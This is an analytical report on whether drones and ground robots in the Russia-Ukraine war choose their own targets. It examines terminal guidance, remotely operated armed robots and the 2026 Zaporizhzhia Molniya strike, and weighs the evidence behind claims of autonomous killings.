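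By the end of 2025, designers had put several consecutive steps of a combat mission under AI control, The New York Times reported, and some drones could identify targets at the end of a flight without human involvement. But no publicly known drone in the war automated every step. Human-piloted drones remained far more common and caused most battlefield wounds. Conflict Armament Research, a private firm that examines captured weapons, had found AI-enhanced components in Russian drones too.

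Euromaidan Press reached a similar conclusion in April 2026. An AI programmer in the National Guard who goes by "Jack" said the existing capabilities were automatic tracking, assisted navigation, terminal guidance and visual lock-on. Kateryna Stepanenko, who studies Russia at ISW, said that Russian operators still chose the target and that drones had become better at chasing it afterwards. "The automatic decision-making component is still missing," she said.

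Her colleagues' report of the previous June had described a Russian drone that supposedly had that component. Either that description was exaggerated or such drones had remained too rare to change the overall assessment. Another interviewee, a National Guard drone developer called "Walrus", told Euromaidan Press that "both sides already have this capability" but did not use it widely, and that he expected adoption to grow over the next 18 months. The finding that no system joined all the stages fairly summarized what most interviewees had seen, but it did not prove that no such drone had flown.

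### Why nobody had joined the stages

Recognizing a target is much harder than following one. A tracker only has to follow a patch of the image that a human has marked, while a drone that selects its own target must first distinguish it from everything else in view. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that AI-assisted drones in battlefield tests regularly missed targets that sharp-eyed pilots spotted. He said the software overlooked many Russian tanks in fields, even though his side had plenty of footage of them to train it on.

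Distance makes this worse. A target that covers only a few pixels gives the software almost nothing to work with, and Jack said that reliability falls quickly at that size. Halving the distance quadruples the number of pixels the target covers, but a drone that has to fly closer is easier to shoot down. Better cameras also help, but good ones are expensive, especially thermal cameras, and the camera is destroyed with the drone.

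Weather and disguise cause a different kind of failure, in which the target may be large and clear but doesn't resemble the training pictures. Software trained on summer terrain can make errors in snow. After Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian drone attack on Russian air bases in June 2025, Russian crews repainted their planes and put tyres on them, which Stepanenko thinks was meant to make the planes look less like the stored images. But CSIS says in places that trained software exposes decoys that fool the human eye. Presumably both happen, depending on whether the developers have seen the trick before. CSIS also reports that developers have to keep retraining their models on new footage.

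More capable software needs more computing power, which adds weight and drains the battery. The drone then has to carry less explosive or fewer sensors, or fly a shorter distance. The extra cost is also hard to justify for a weapon that flies once, when an ordinary drone with a trained pilot can often do the job.

A drone made of good components can still fail often, because they all have to work on the same flight. If a hypothetical drone's software handled navigation, detection, selection and final approach, and got each right four times out of five, all four would go right on only about 41 percent of flights. Brian Streem, who runs Vermeer, a company whose drones navigate by terrain images, told Euromaidan Press that his impressive matching software was one piece among some 35 others that had to work. Ukrainian companies have also tended to sell separate modules that fit many kinds of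 drone, so few of them have had to make an entire mission work.

Sources told Euromaidan Press that many Ukrainians, and even Russians, were wary of autonomous weapons, especially if false alarms could lead to friendly fire. Killing soldiers on the crew's own side is worse than wasting a drone on a missed truck, so an army may rationally let software pursue a target long before it lets software choose one.

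Ukrainian policy also favours keeping a human involved. In LB.ua's interview *Питання не в тому як досягти 100 автономності* (2026), Danylo Tsvok of the defence ministry's AI centre says that reaching 100 percent autonomy is not the question, and describes an approach with a human in the loop. Fedorov had said in 2025 that the government was trying to stimulate "every stage of autonomy". These positions are compatible, since a ministry can pay for every stage and still keep a person between two of them. But the person would then be there because of policy, which can change faster than the technology.

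### What had changed by December 2026

Terminal guidance had become ordinary. According to Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, it arrived on Ukrainian FPV drones at large scale in 2025. In spring 2026 it spread to fixed-wing "middle-strike" drones, which attack Russian supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the contested zone. Axe contrasted this with the experience of Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who left a Ukrainian FPV team in early 2025, disillusioned by jamming. By August, Ukrainian units had more than 70 types of weapon system that use AI and machine vision to hit targets, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Сили оборони вже мають понад 70 систем з АІ і компʼютерним зором* (2026). ISW's judgement that nobody used such drones at scale no longer holds. However, the count does not show how many of these types choose targets.

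Recognition seems to have improved as well. In October 2026, Radio Svoboda's *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* quoted an enthusiastic speaker as saying that AI at the front could detect a target from a kilometre away and put a little square on it when you might not even see it yourself. That is twice the distance at which the manufacturer said in May 2025 that FPV cameras failed. The claim is one person's praise rather than a measurement, and any system would do better on a clear day with a large truck as the target, but it agrees with what companies had been promising.

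Bad weather may hinder drone attacks less than it used to. In November, Axe (2026) reported in *Ukraine's pricey mid-range drones hit Russian vehicles up close again* that Ukrainian crews had used Darts, a type of middle-strike drone, against Russian assault groups in fog. Fog hides targets from ordinary cameras, but a hit in fog doesn't by itself show whether software or a crew found the vehicle.

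The larger change is in target selection. Radio Svoboda's title translates as "Found it, hit it. Now without the operator", which describes much more than a drone following a target that an operator has marked on a screen. On 5 December, Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, cited the AIN and Molfar study of Russian weapons and wrote that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. If that is right, the April finding that no weapon does all of this is out of date, though it may still be true of most drones in use.

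Kryzhanivska also reported that Russia had struck Kyiv on 2 December with drones that use autonomous guidance. Autonomous guidance can mean navigation alone, so the strike is not by itself evidence that software selected the targets. The Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin, whom she cites, thinks Russia sent about 60 to 65 jet-powered drones at the city in daylight over 48 hours partly to calibrate their optical guidance and to collect footage of the results. If he is right, Russia is still working on how its drones make their final approach and has probably not perfected the harder task of having them choose targets.

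Other Ukrainian reporting was more cautious. In September, УНН's *Без GPS и постоянной связи* (2026) described AI that navigates, recognises targets and corrects the route under jamming but cannot yet fully replace the operator. President Zelenskyy warned that AI could take over battlefield decisions within months, and RBC-Ukraine put that forecast to experts in October in *Рік до війни без людей?* (2026). As late as 1 December, 24 Kanal's *Война становится похожей на "Терминатора"* (2026) still described the war of autonomous machines as a future one, while noting that drones could already work after losing their operator's signal. These sources are consistent if fielded drones that choose their own targets exist in small numbers and the rest still need a pilot.

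### Whether the human decision ends at lock-on

Knutov would almost certainly be right if every death that terminal guidance helped to cause counted as a killing by an autonomous weapon. The New York Times reported at the end of 2025 that drones with new autonomous features were in daily combat use. A careless summary could easily turn that into the claim that autonomous AI kills every day. Such a summary omits the pilot, and whether the claim is true depends on what the pilot decides.

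At Borysivka the pilot and navigator decided nearly everything. They knew why they were attacking the building, checked it against a map and agreed on it before Lipa flipped the switch. The software then only steered the drone. Defenders of terminal guidance can fairly compare it with an artillery shell, which also flies on for many seconds after its crew can no longer recall it, and which no one credits with choosing its target. Under the narrow reading of Knutov's claim, deaths in such attacks do not count as killings by autonomous weapons.

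The comparison with a shell is imperfect because a drone's tracker can lose its target, whereas a shell cannot redirect itself in flight. In the 2024 footage, the Lancet turned away from the armoured vehicle and hit debris that no operator had chosen. A person standing by the debris would have died without being anyone's target. Defenders of the comparison can answer that this was a tracking error, much like a shell falling short, and that the drone did not weigh the debris against other targets. That answer holds only if the drone does not search for a replacement target, because such a search would make the attack autonomous.

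Longer range also weakens the comparison because the scene can change before impact. In 72 seconds, a soldier can raise his hands or a civilian car can pull up beside the truck. A pilot with a working link might see this and break off. Robert Hamilton, a retired US Army officer who studies the region, asked in WhoWhatWhy whether drones could be trained to judge if civilians are too close to a legitimate target. Public descriptions of pixel lock do not suggest that it makes this judgment. That is a good reason to keep the final stretch short, and it is relevant to whether an attack is lawful, but a human still picked the truck.

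The case is harder to judge when the software draws a square on a target that the pilot cannot see. The software searches for and recognises the target, and may provide the only evidence that it exists. A pilot who taps "approve" under fire, with the link about to fail, contributes little beyond permission. Peter Asaro, a philosopher and vice chair of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, told The New York Times that the capacity to select targets autonomously is "a moral line that should not be crossed". Critics of these systems could add that only the approval step keeps them from crossing it.

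Defenders reasonably reply that soldiers have long attacked things they could not see, relying on a radar echo or a voice on the radio. A pilot also knows things the recognition software does not, such as where friendly troops are, whether villagers have left and what the surveillance drone showed five minutes ago. He can refuse the target for any of these reasons, as the test pilot in western Ukraine refused the lock on his own van.

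But much of that knowledge is about the place, not the object. The pilot may know that anything on this road is probably Russian, but not whether the thing in the square is a truck, a decoy or an ambulance. An artillery observer who reports a truck has usually seen one, and the gunners can ask him what he saw. The pilot can't check the square that way, and the officer's complaint about missed tanks is a good reason not to trust it blindly.

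The pilot's approval still affects how a death is counted. If the drone attacks only when a person approves that particular square, and the person can decline, a human has selected the target, however poorly. The death then belongs with the semi-autonomous strikes, not with what Knutov described. This is true even if nobody properly verified the target, which is arguably worse than an honest mistake by a careful pilot.

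Pilots who regularly reject squares are making choices. But if they approve every square, the drone would have attacked the same people without a pilot, and developers could remove the approval step with little practical effect. The New York Times notes that talented coders could copy and modify many of the inexpensive Ukrainian systems that now have a human override. If Radio Svoboda's title is literally true, the software chooses the target on flights where no one has to approve the square, and any resulting death counts as a killing by an autonomous weapon.

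## Armed ground robots and who fires them

Retellings of Knutov's claim include ground robots as well as the Marsianin-2 drone, and by May 2026 Ukrainian units had robots that carried guns and explosives. Under the narrow reading, a death counts only if the robot selected the person or object it attacked. In the actions that reporters and officers have described in detail, a soldier chose the target remotely.

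### The main armed types

The Droid TW 12.7 is the best known of these robots. Built by the Ukrainian company DevDroid, it is a small tracked vehicle with a Browning 12.7 mm heavy machine gun. Ukraine's defence ministry approved it in December 2024 after combat trials. Euromaidan Press (2024) reported that its operator controls it from a tablet. The operator also aims the turret remotely. The gun has 300 rounds and the robot costs $26,000 to $29,000, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat robot equipped with Browning 12.7 mm heavy machine gun* (2025). Harding (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, still described it as "remotely operated rather than fully autonomous" in the month of Knutov's claim.

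DevDroid's lighter model, the Droid TW 7.62, adds a ballistic computer that improves its aim and some AI that detects targets, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Droid TW 7.62 UGV Helps Repel Russian Assault*. It also has a human operator. A third model, the Droid NW 40, fires 40 mm grenades up to 1.5 kilometres, and nothing in Harding's description suggests that it chooses its own targets.

Tencore's Termit is a carrier that can be armed with a remote weapon station, a motorised gun mount with cameras that a soldier aims from a distance. Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine's Tencore says UGVs used in “small numbers” in combat roles*, reported that the Termit can take a grenade launcher or either of two machine guns, and that soldiers sometimes fit their own mounts instead. Termits that look alike in a photograph may therefore have quite different aiming equipment.

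The simplest armed robots are explosive charges on wheels or tracks. In January 2026 a Ukrainian brigade released footage of one that carried 12 anti-tank mines to a building where Russian troops were sheltering, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian research group. Whoever steers such a robot chooses the target, since it has no gun to aim.

### Assaults and surrenders

In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, in what the newsletter The Counteroffensive (2025) called the first successful all-drone assault. Dozens of air and ground drones took part, some with gun turrets and some packed with explosives. The planners wanted to test whether several drone units could coordinate an attack. Reuters' *Ukrainian brigade pioneers remote-controlled ground assaults* (2025) describes what seems to be the same operation, by the Khartiia Brigade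 of the National Guard. Its soldiers remotely drove a vehicle armed with a machine gun across the snow under Russian artillery fire, and infantry attacked afterwards.

404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots* relays a Wall Street Journal account of a Khartiia attack north of Kharkiv with 50 aerial drones and an unspecified number of ground robots. The article appears to date the attack to December 2025, so this was either a second operation or the Lyptsi one with the wrong year. A brigade spokesperson told the Journal that soldiers found Russian corpses when they went in to secure the position. The aerial drones could have killed these Russians, so the corpses do not show that a ground robot killed anyone.

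The best evidence about who controls the robots comes from an assault in the Kharkiv region that The Times of London witnessed, so it does not depend on the unit's account alone. *Russian men v Ukrainian robots* (Tucker, 2025), published on 9 February 2025, described more than five armed robots crossing a field towards a Russian trench and taking turns to fire. Soldiers from Khartiia's robotics platoon steered them with joysticks from a few kilometres behind, using video from a drone overhead.

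Even so, other accounts described these robots as AI-controlled. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents with AI-generated summaries. Its *Ukrainian Military Deploys AI-Driven Robotic Forces in Combat* (2025) calls the robots "AI-controlled" and mentions the joystick one sentence later. Some press summaries on the same page add that humans made the final decision to fire. AI may have helped with aiming, but somebody who read only the first sentence would think the robots had fought by themselves.

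The best-known capture was in July 2025, also in the Kharkiv region. The Ukrainian army had lost soldiers trying to storm a Russian trench, so the 3rd Assault Brigade sent small wagon-like robots instead, each carrying 30 kilograms of explosives. A New York Times report, which the Deccan Herald reprinted in April 2026, calls them "remotely controlled". An aerial drone dropped a bomb to clear a path, then one robot drove in and blew up while the others stayed back. A cardboard sign with a request to surrender then appeared above the trench, and two Russian soldiers came out.

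The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) had published a different version in August 2025, in which a robot launched a rocket and broadcast an order to surrender or die, and seventeen Russians emerged. The two articles probably describe the same event, because both place the capture in the Kharkiv region in the summer of 2025, and the officer who commanded the attack in The New York Times' account led a robot unit of the brigade that the Inquirer names. Video supports the account with two prisoners, and the figure of seventeen may come from another attack or from a retelling. According to Ukrinform's *Ukrainian forces use ground robots to seize enemy position, capture Russian soldiers*, the brigade announced the capture on Telegram as the first surrender to ground robots in history.

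In April 2026, a month before Knutov spoke, Zelenskyy announced that unmanned platforms alone had taken an enemy position for the first time. He gave no exact location or scale. *Zelensky Says Kyiv Seized a Russian Position With Drones and Robots* (The Moscow Times, 2026) quotes Ivan Stupak, a former Ukrainian security service officer, as saying it was probably "a small, secondary position". The New York Times linked the announcement to the July 2025 trench, while 404 Media thought it fitted Khartiia's December attack, although the Journal had reported no surrender there. Zelenskyy claimed that no infantry went in, but he did not claim that the machines steered themselves.

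Three Russian soldiers also surrendered to a remotely piloted ground vehicle near Lyman in January 2026. The July 2025 capture seems to predate this, although the Lowy Institute describes the Lyman surrender as probably the first of its kind.

### Robots that fired on Russian soldiers

A Droid TW 12.7 reportedly defended a crossroads for 45 days in the summer of 2025. An army spokesperson explained in Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026) that aerial drones watched for movement and sent back what they saw. Once a threat was confirmed, an operator about 10 kilometres away received a signal and fired the machine gun. *Our terminator* (2025), from the Ukrainian military's news service ArmyInform, also places the operators in a secure shelter. The robot withdrew to a covered location every evening, according to Defence Leaders' *Ukrainian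 Combat Robot Holds Frontline Position for Six Weeks*.

The OECD monitor's *Ukrainian AI Robot Gunner Repels Russian Forces on Eastern Front* (2026) again credits software: "the AI system directly engaged enemy forces". The robot may well have had some automatic navigation, as the entry states, but by the army's own account a person fired the gun.

The claim that no Russian got past the crossroads comes only from the unit, its corps and the manufacturer. Much of it goes back to Mykola Zinkevych, call sign Makar, who commands the robot company NC13 and described the defence to DevDroid. He also told CNN about the trench capture, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine developing game-changing alternative to infantry in war against Russia, CNN reports* (2026). The evidence for the two most famous successes of Ukraine's ground robots therefore depends heavily on one man, who has an interest in presenting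 them favourably.

Around 29 November 2025, a Droid TW 12.7 of the 5th Assault Brigade encountered a Russian MT-LB armoured carrier at night on a road outside Kostyantynivka. According to the brigade, the robot killed at least four Russians (Trench Art, *The Ukrainian Robot That Battled A Russian Armored Vehicle Has A Name*, 2025). Army Recognition (2025) used footage released by the brigade to describe the destroyed carrier and the troops riding on it.

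The deadliest reported attack took place in Kupiansk in late February 2026. Russian soldiers were using a school as an ammunition store and a base for a drone team, and had put nets over the windows to keep drones out. Lieutenant Andrii Kopach of the Khartia Corps sent robots through a snowstorm at night. One fired thermobaric rockets, which are especially destructive in closed spaces, to drive the Russians from the windows. Two others then exploded in or near the building and set off the ammunition. Kopach told The New York Times that the school collapsed with at least nine soldiers inside, and that an aerial drone killed one who crawled out. By his account, the drivers and pilots worked from a city far from the front, using relays for the video and commands.

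A Droid TW 7.62 killed two Russians lying in ambush and helped repel an assault, according to razomua.media's *Droid TW‑7.62 by DevDroid repelled an assault*, which relies on information from the manufacturer. The article says the robot "detected" the two men, but an operator from a unit called Disney Squad was controlling it. Detection software may have found the men first without deciding whether to shoot.

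The reported scale grew in November 2026, when Russian Telegram channels described an attack near Lyman by 28 robots of Ukraine's Third Army Corps. Two had automatic grenade launchers, 18 carried two anti-tank launchers each, and eight were explosive charges, according to Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*. The channels said that Russian forces repelled the attack. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, agreed that Russian drones won. Neither account gives evidence that the robots chose their own targets, and Defense Express calls the gun and rocket carriers "remotely operated".

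### Missions, orders and deaths

Ukraine's ground robots completed 171,253 missions in the first ten months of 2026, based on the sum of the defence ministry's monthly figures in Ukrinform's *НРК уперше виконали понад 30 тисяч логістичних та евакуаційних місій за місяць* (2026). The last column shows the average number of missions per day in each month.

| Month of 2026 | Missions | Average per day |
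|---|---|---|
| January | 7,511 | 242 |
| February | 7,960 | 284 |
| March | 9,072 | 293 |
| April | 11,028 | 368 |
| May | 14,059 | 454 |
| June | 16,663 | 555 |
| July | 19,935 | 643 |
| August | 25,136 | 811 |
| September | 28,491 | 950 |
| October | 31,398 | 1,013 |

Ukrinform describes all of these as supply and evacuation missions. In April, however, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence (2026) called the March missions "combat and logistical", and The New York Times described all 9,000 or so as missions by robots with explosives, machine guns or other weapons. The newspaper's account is very hard to reconcile with the later series. Khomenko (2026), reporting the ministry's June update, also described the first 50,000 missions of the year as logistics and medical evacuation.

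Farrell (2026), in *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*, wrote that the vast majority of the missions were simple supply runs but also listed strikes among the robots' tasks, so it is unclear whether the total includes a small number of attacks or leaves them out. The ministry has not given a percentage for attacks. Tencore sells armed robots, so its co-founder Roman Tkachenko has little reason to understate their use. He told Rozouvan in July that only "a very small number" of the company's robots served in combat roles, though combat missions were growing every month.

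The series also counts only completed missions. Units log each one in Delta, the army's battlefield software, and specialists from Brave1, the government's defence-technology cluster, verify it. The unit then earns points to spend on equipment, so it has a good reason to report every success. According to the Lowy Institute, one Ukrainian officer said that robots fail to reach their destination four times out of five in some conditions, so crews may attempt many more missions than the series records.

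Orders have grown along with missions. Euromaidan Press (2026) reported in May that the ministry planned to contract for 25,000 robots in the first half of 2026, twice the total for 2025. By the end of July, Ukraine had ordered more than 22,000, according to UNITED24 Media's *US Military Invests $115 Million in Ground Robots* (2026). The Belarusian news site Charter97 gives Zelenskyy's target for the year as 50,000. Delivery figures are less complete. Of the 3,062 robots that units had ordered through the DOT-Chain marketplace by May, 1,028 had arrived. Tencore said in July that it had delivered more than 4,000 of its robots, but over an unstated period. These figures combine armed robots with cargo carriers and mine-layers.

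Russia uses ground robots too, but Ukraine's counts conflict. Ukraine says it hit more than 4,000 of them in 2026, while its General Staff's separate tally for the whole period since 2022 stood at 3,213 on 23 November (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). The two tallies may count different things, such as hits and confirmed losses. Ukraine also says the losses force Russia to use troops and armour for supply runs, which suggests that many of the robots were carrying cargo.

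Nobody has published a reliable total of people killed by ground robots. The accounts from Kostyantynivka, Kupiansk and the Droid TW 7.62's ambush add up to at least 14 deaths, assuming none of the other soldiers in the school survived and excluding the one killed by the aerial drone. The real number is probably higher, because units publish only some of their footage and the Lowy Institute says videos of robots shooting soldiers are becoming common.

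### Turrets that find targets themselves

A gun turret can automatically detect movement, classify the moving object as a person or vehicle, keep the gun pointed at it and correct the aim for distance. A person still has to decide that the target is an enemy and fire.

DevDroid's detection system works mainly on the first two tasks. Its daytime camera can detect people up to 1,000 metres away and its thermal camera up to 600 or 700 metres, depending on the weather, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian DevDroid Deploys AI-Driven Target Detection for UGV Platforms*. One mode is for detecting people, and another alerts the operator to any change in the scene. On this description, the software flags something for the operator, who decides what it is and whether to shoot.

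The Zmiy Droid 12.7, an armoured machine-gun robot that joined Ukraine's fleet in January 2026, is a less certain case. OECD's *Deployment of AI-Enabled Zmiy Droid 12.7 Combat Robot in Ukraine* (2026) credits it with "autonomous target tracking and engagement". Read literally, that could describe a turret that selects and shoots people by itself. It could also describe one that keeps its gun on a moving vehicle after an operator has chosen it, much as aerial terminal guidance follows a marked truck. The wording is weak evidence because the OECD monitor also labelled joystick-driven robots as AI-controlled.

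Turning an alert into an automatic shot would be technically easy if the detector can already find a person and the motors can already aim the gun, because a developer would only have to let the software fire. The weapon would be autonomous under all three definitions, and it could be dangerously crude. A detector that reacts to any movement would react to a soldier raising a piece of cardboard as well as to one raising a rifle. In the Kharkiv trench, the robots' operators had other charges ready but held them back when the cardboard sign appeared.

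Shooting at drones differs from shooting at people, partly because the operator has so little time. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres in 18 seconds. A man running at 3 metres a second needs more than three minutes to cross the 600 metres at which DevDroid's thermal camera might detect him, so an operator usually has time to look twice. A drone also cannot surrender or be a civilian. The main risks of a mistake are shooting down a friendly drone, hitting a crewed aircraft, or hitting whatever is behind the target.

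The US Army has adapted a remote weapon station to shoot at small drones. Its fire-control software combines data from the vehicle's sensors to aim at moving drones while the vehicle is also moving, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Armaments Center develops new counter-UAS capability* (2026). A human gunner would find this extremely difficult, but automating the aiming does not determine who authorises the shot. A turret that also chose which drones to shoot would be an autonomous weapon in the same way as the Phalanx naval gun. It could work every day without killing anybody, so even widespread use of such turrets would not support Knutov's claim.

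### Why driving is harder to automate than flying

Ukrainian officials told Washington Technology that planning and carrying out a ground robot mission is significantly harder than flying a drone, because there are so many more obstacles, and that people wrongly assume any drone pilot can do it. An error of a metre or two rarely matters for a drone a hundred metres up, but a ground robot can get stuck after an error of half a metre. It has to distinguish tall grass from a ditch under tall grass, and a shallow puddle from a flooded crater. Shelling can also make a map of the route wrong overnight.

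RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026), an April commentary from the American research organisation, found that ground robots were still mostly remotely operated and that their autonomy tended to cover specific tasks, such as highlighting enemy positions. It compares making them more autonomous with developing Waymo's driverless taxis. City driving is hard even with traffic laws and fairly consistent road markings, and a battlefield is at least as complex and demands a lot of computing power. Putting the computer on the robot makes the robot more expensive, while putting it elsewhere requires a data link that jammers can attack.

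Hills and buildings block radio signals to a low ground robot more easily than to an aircraft, and blasts, shrapnel or rough ground can cut a fibre-optic control cable. Crews have added Starlink terminals, backup radios and airborne relays, according to the Lowy Institute. Ukrainian developers were also working on autonomous navigation at the time. AI drove almost to the end of the Lava regiment's supply run in October 2026, which suggests that the developers have made real progress.

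Ground robots could still fire automatically before they can drive themselves reliably, because a machine-gun robot parked at a crossroads does not need to drive for most of the day. Ukrainian officials cite responsibility as the reason for keeping soldiers in control. The defence analyst Olena Kryzhanivska told Washington Technology that Ukrainians oppose letting ground robots decide to kill because children and elderly people still live in combat areas. These are credible statements of policy, but they do not prove that every unit follows it.

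### Daily deaths under remote control

Ground robots could kill people every day even if soldiers chose every target. Suppose, for illustration, that Ukrainian units carried out one armed attack for every hundred supply and evacuation missions. They would have made between four and five attacks a day in May 2026 and about ten a day in October. If one attack in five killed someone, robots would have caused an average of nearly one death a day in May and two in October. No one has published the data to check these assumptions, and units have described far too few deaths in detail to establish a daily pattern.

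Showing that autonomous robots kill daily would require a record of robots firing, day after day, at people no operator had picked. Public accounts of ground combat contain nothing close to that. The reported assaults instead relied on soldiers with tablets, joysticks and video links. On what is known, the ground-robot part of Knutov's claim may be right about the killing but has no good support on autonomy. Combat footage makes the two easy to confuse, because a machine gun fired remotely looks the same as one fired by software.

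## Deaths attributed to machines that chose the target

Two reports from this war describe people killed by small aircraft after software picked the target with no pilot in contact. In one, three civilians died in the city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. In the other, a Ukrainian drone maker says a couple of Russian soldiers died in a test near Bakhmut in 2024. Journalists, officials and analysts have called several other weapons fully autonomous, mostly without identifying anyone those weapons killed.

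### The gas station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine. RBC-Ukraine reported two dead and nine wounded that day. The death toll later rose to three: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student who died in hospital; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

Seven weeks later, The New York Times reported that an experimental AI system had guided the drone that killed them. Most of what the public knows about the case comes from that investigation. Meduza, an independent Russian news site, lists the evidence in some detail in its summary, *NYT*.

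The drone was a Molniya ("Lightning"), a cheap plywood aircraft that Russians build close to the front. A pilot normally flies it by radio, and its declared range is up to 40 kilometres, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia's AI drone can't be jammed or detected* (2026). Ukrainian investigators believe that someone instead programmed this one to fly to the gas station, and that as it approached, software trained to recognise propane tanks was supposed to find one and steer the drone into it.

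The drone failed to get around a building near the gas station and exploded there before reaching the tanks, according to The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet. CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) adds that it hit a wall and that the explosion scattered shrapnel. On this account, neither the crew nor the software picked out the three people who died. But the crew chose to attack a gas station in a city, which endangered civilians whatever the software did next.

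### What investigators found in the drones

The Molniyas that Ukrainian experts examined had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The drone that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. This is especially useful evidence because it concerns the fatal drone, while much of the other evidence comes from the wrecks of other drones.

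Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin computers inside the drones. These small civilian modules for robotics and computer vision cost a few hundred dollars. The New York Times sent photographs of the hardware to Nvidia, which confirmed the model. According to The Insider, Nvidia denied selling the modules in Russia but acknowledged that resellers offer them widely and that it cannot trace each one.

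The type of computer suggests what the drone was for. According to Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, a Raspberry Pi 4, a hobbyist's computer the size of a credit card, is powerful enough to navigate by comparing camera images with stored ones. Russia already uses a module of that class, called Susanin, on some Molniyas. Similar hardware can also keep a drone on course towards a moving target that an operator has chosen. The more expensive Jetson can also detect and classify possible targets. Whoever fitted it to a disposable plywood aircraft probably wanted more than navigation, although the builders could have used it because they already had it.

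The best evidence about target selection comes from the drone's memory. Ukrainian officials said that a module from the attack was not encrypted, so experts could view its stored terrain images, which the drone could have used to stay on its programmed course. The experts also examined code that they said showed what kinds of object the software had been trained to recognise and attack.

A weapon that can recognise a list of objects is not necessarily autonomous. DevDroid's turret, for example, uses recognition software to alert an operator, who then decides whether to shoot. But a drone with no radio link cannot alert an operator, and any recording it made would be lost in the explosion, so the most likely use for a propane-tank detector on such a drone is to steer it at a propane tank.

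Outsiders still have to trust the Ukrainian reading of the code, because Meduza and The Insider describe the code without reproducing any of it. Readers cannot check whether the code made the drone attack the first tank it detected, the biggest one, or the one nearest to a point the crew had entered. That detail affects whether the crew or the drone chose the target.

It is also unclear how much investigators recovered from the drone that killed people. Meduza reports that they examined its wreckage and that of other Molniyas, but The Insider reports that the Nvidia computers were in other drones. Some drones in the attack failed to detonate and stayed largely intact. Ukrainian officials showed American reporters two wrecks, and the reporters photographed a Jetson in each, but the wreck of the fatal drone does not appear in their article. Claims about what the fatal drone's software did therefore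 assume that it was built and programmed like the others.

That assumption is reasonable because Ukraine had already found wrecks with a camera, a small computer and no antenna before 6 July. Ukrainian officials also say that Russia had been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. Three days after the strike, Euromaidan Press reported that Ukrainian crews had shot down an AI Molniya over the city, the first confirmed interception of that version. It also had a camera, a small computer and no antenna. According to preliminary Ukrainian assessments, the main operator is Russia's 50th Varyag brigade, working alongside Rubicon, a unit that tests new drones.

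The electronic warfare specialist Serhii Beskrestnov noticed that the intercepted drone also had a separate circuit that would set off an explosion if somebody opened the top cover. This helps explain why investigators might have few intact computers to show. It also makes it slightly surprising that the drone's memory was readable. Perhaps the builders trusted the explosive and did not bother with encryption.

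Other outlets' reports add less confirmation than one might expect from their number. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* describes a recovered drone that also had only a camera and a computer, but the article too relies on Beskrestnov, who advises the Ukrainian government. Only the photographs and Nvidia's answer do not depend on the word of Ukrainian officials, and they identify the hardware without showing how the software behaved.

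### What else could explain the attack

The drones that investigators examined seem unlikely to have used a fibre-optic cable, although one would explain both the missing antenna and the radio silence, since it would carry the commands and video. Beskrestnov warned in July that Russia was already testing a fibre-optic Molniya. But such a drone has to carry a spool and trail a cable, and the descriptions of the wrecks mention neither. A crew watching through a cable would also have little need for software that recognises propane tanks by itself. A cable would explain the fatal drone only if that drone differed from the rest.

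Perhaps a pilot chose the tank and the drone only finished the attack. Russia had put automatic lock-on into Molniyas before, as Beskrestnov explained in Kohanets's *Russian Molniya Drones Add Machine-Vision Tracking, Boosting Range and Overcoming Signal Loss*. He knew this from intercepted footage, so those drones were transmitting video, which a pilot needs to mark a target. Jamming can stop a drone from receiving its pilot's commands, but the drone normally keeps transmitting, and a listener nearby could detect the signal. The whole group's radio silence therefore counts against this explanation.

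The drone may instead have been flying to fixed coordinates, which is harder to rule out. A crew could have entered the position of the tanks before launch, and the drone could have navigated there by matching terrain images, as a cruise missile does. It would need no antenna and transmit nothing. The stored terrain images fit this explanation as well as they fit the Ukrainian one. So does the crash, since a drone on a fixed path will hit a building in its way.

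The main evidence that the drone chose its target is its recognition code and more powerful computer, but neither shows that the software was making decisions on this flight. An experimental drone might carry a recognition program that its crew had switched off, or one that ran only for testing. A log from the flight would settle the question, and footage of another drone from the group turning off its course towards a tank might too. Neither Meduza nor The Insider describes such evidence. A captured crew member could also explain what instructions the drone had.

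Specialists have nevertheless drawn fairly firm conclusions. Kateryna Bondar, a senior fellow at CSIS, called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians, according to The Insider. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. Dubow's headline, *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* (2026), is more confident than his text, where he writes that the strike "may be the first case" for Russia.

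The fatal drone may have chosen its own target, and drones of its type probably do. Missing antennas, silent flight, a suitable computer and a target detector together make a good circumstantial case. Ukrainian officials have an interest in portraying Russia as reckless, but to invent this evidence they would have had to mislead reporters about what the computers contained. Nothing in the photographs or Nvidia's answer contradicts them.

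### How much the Molniya chose

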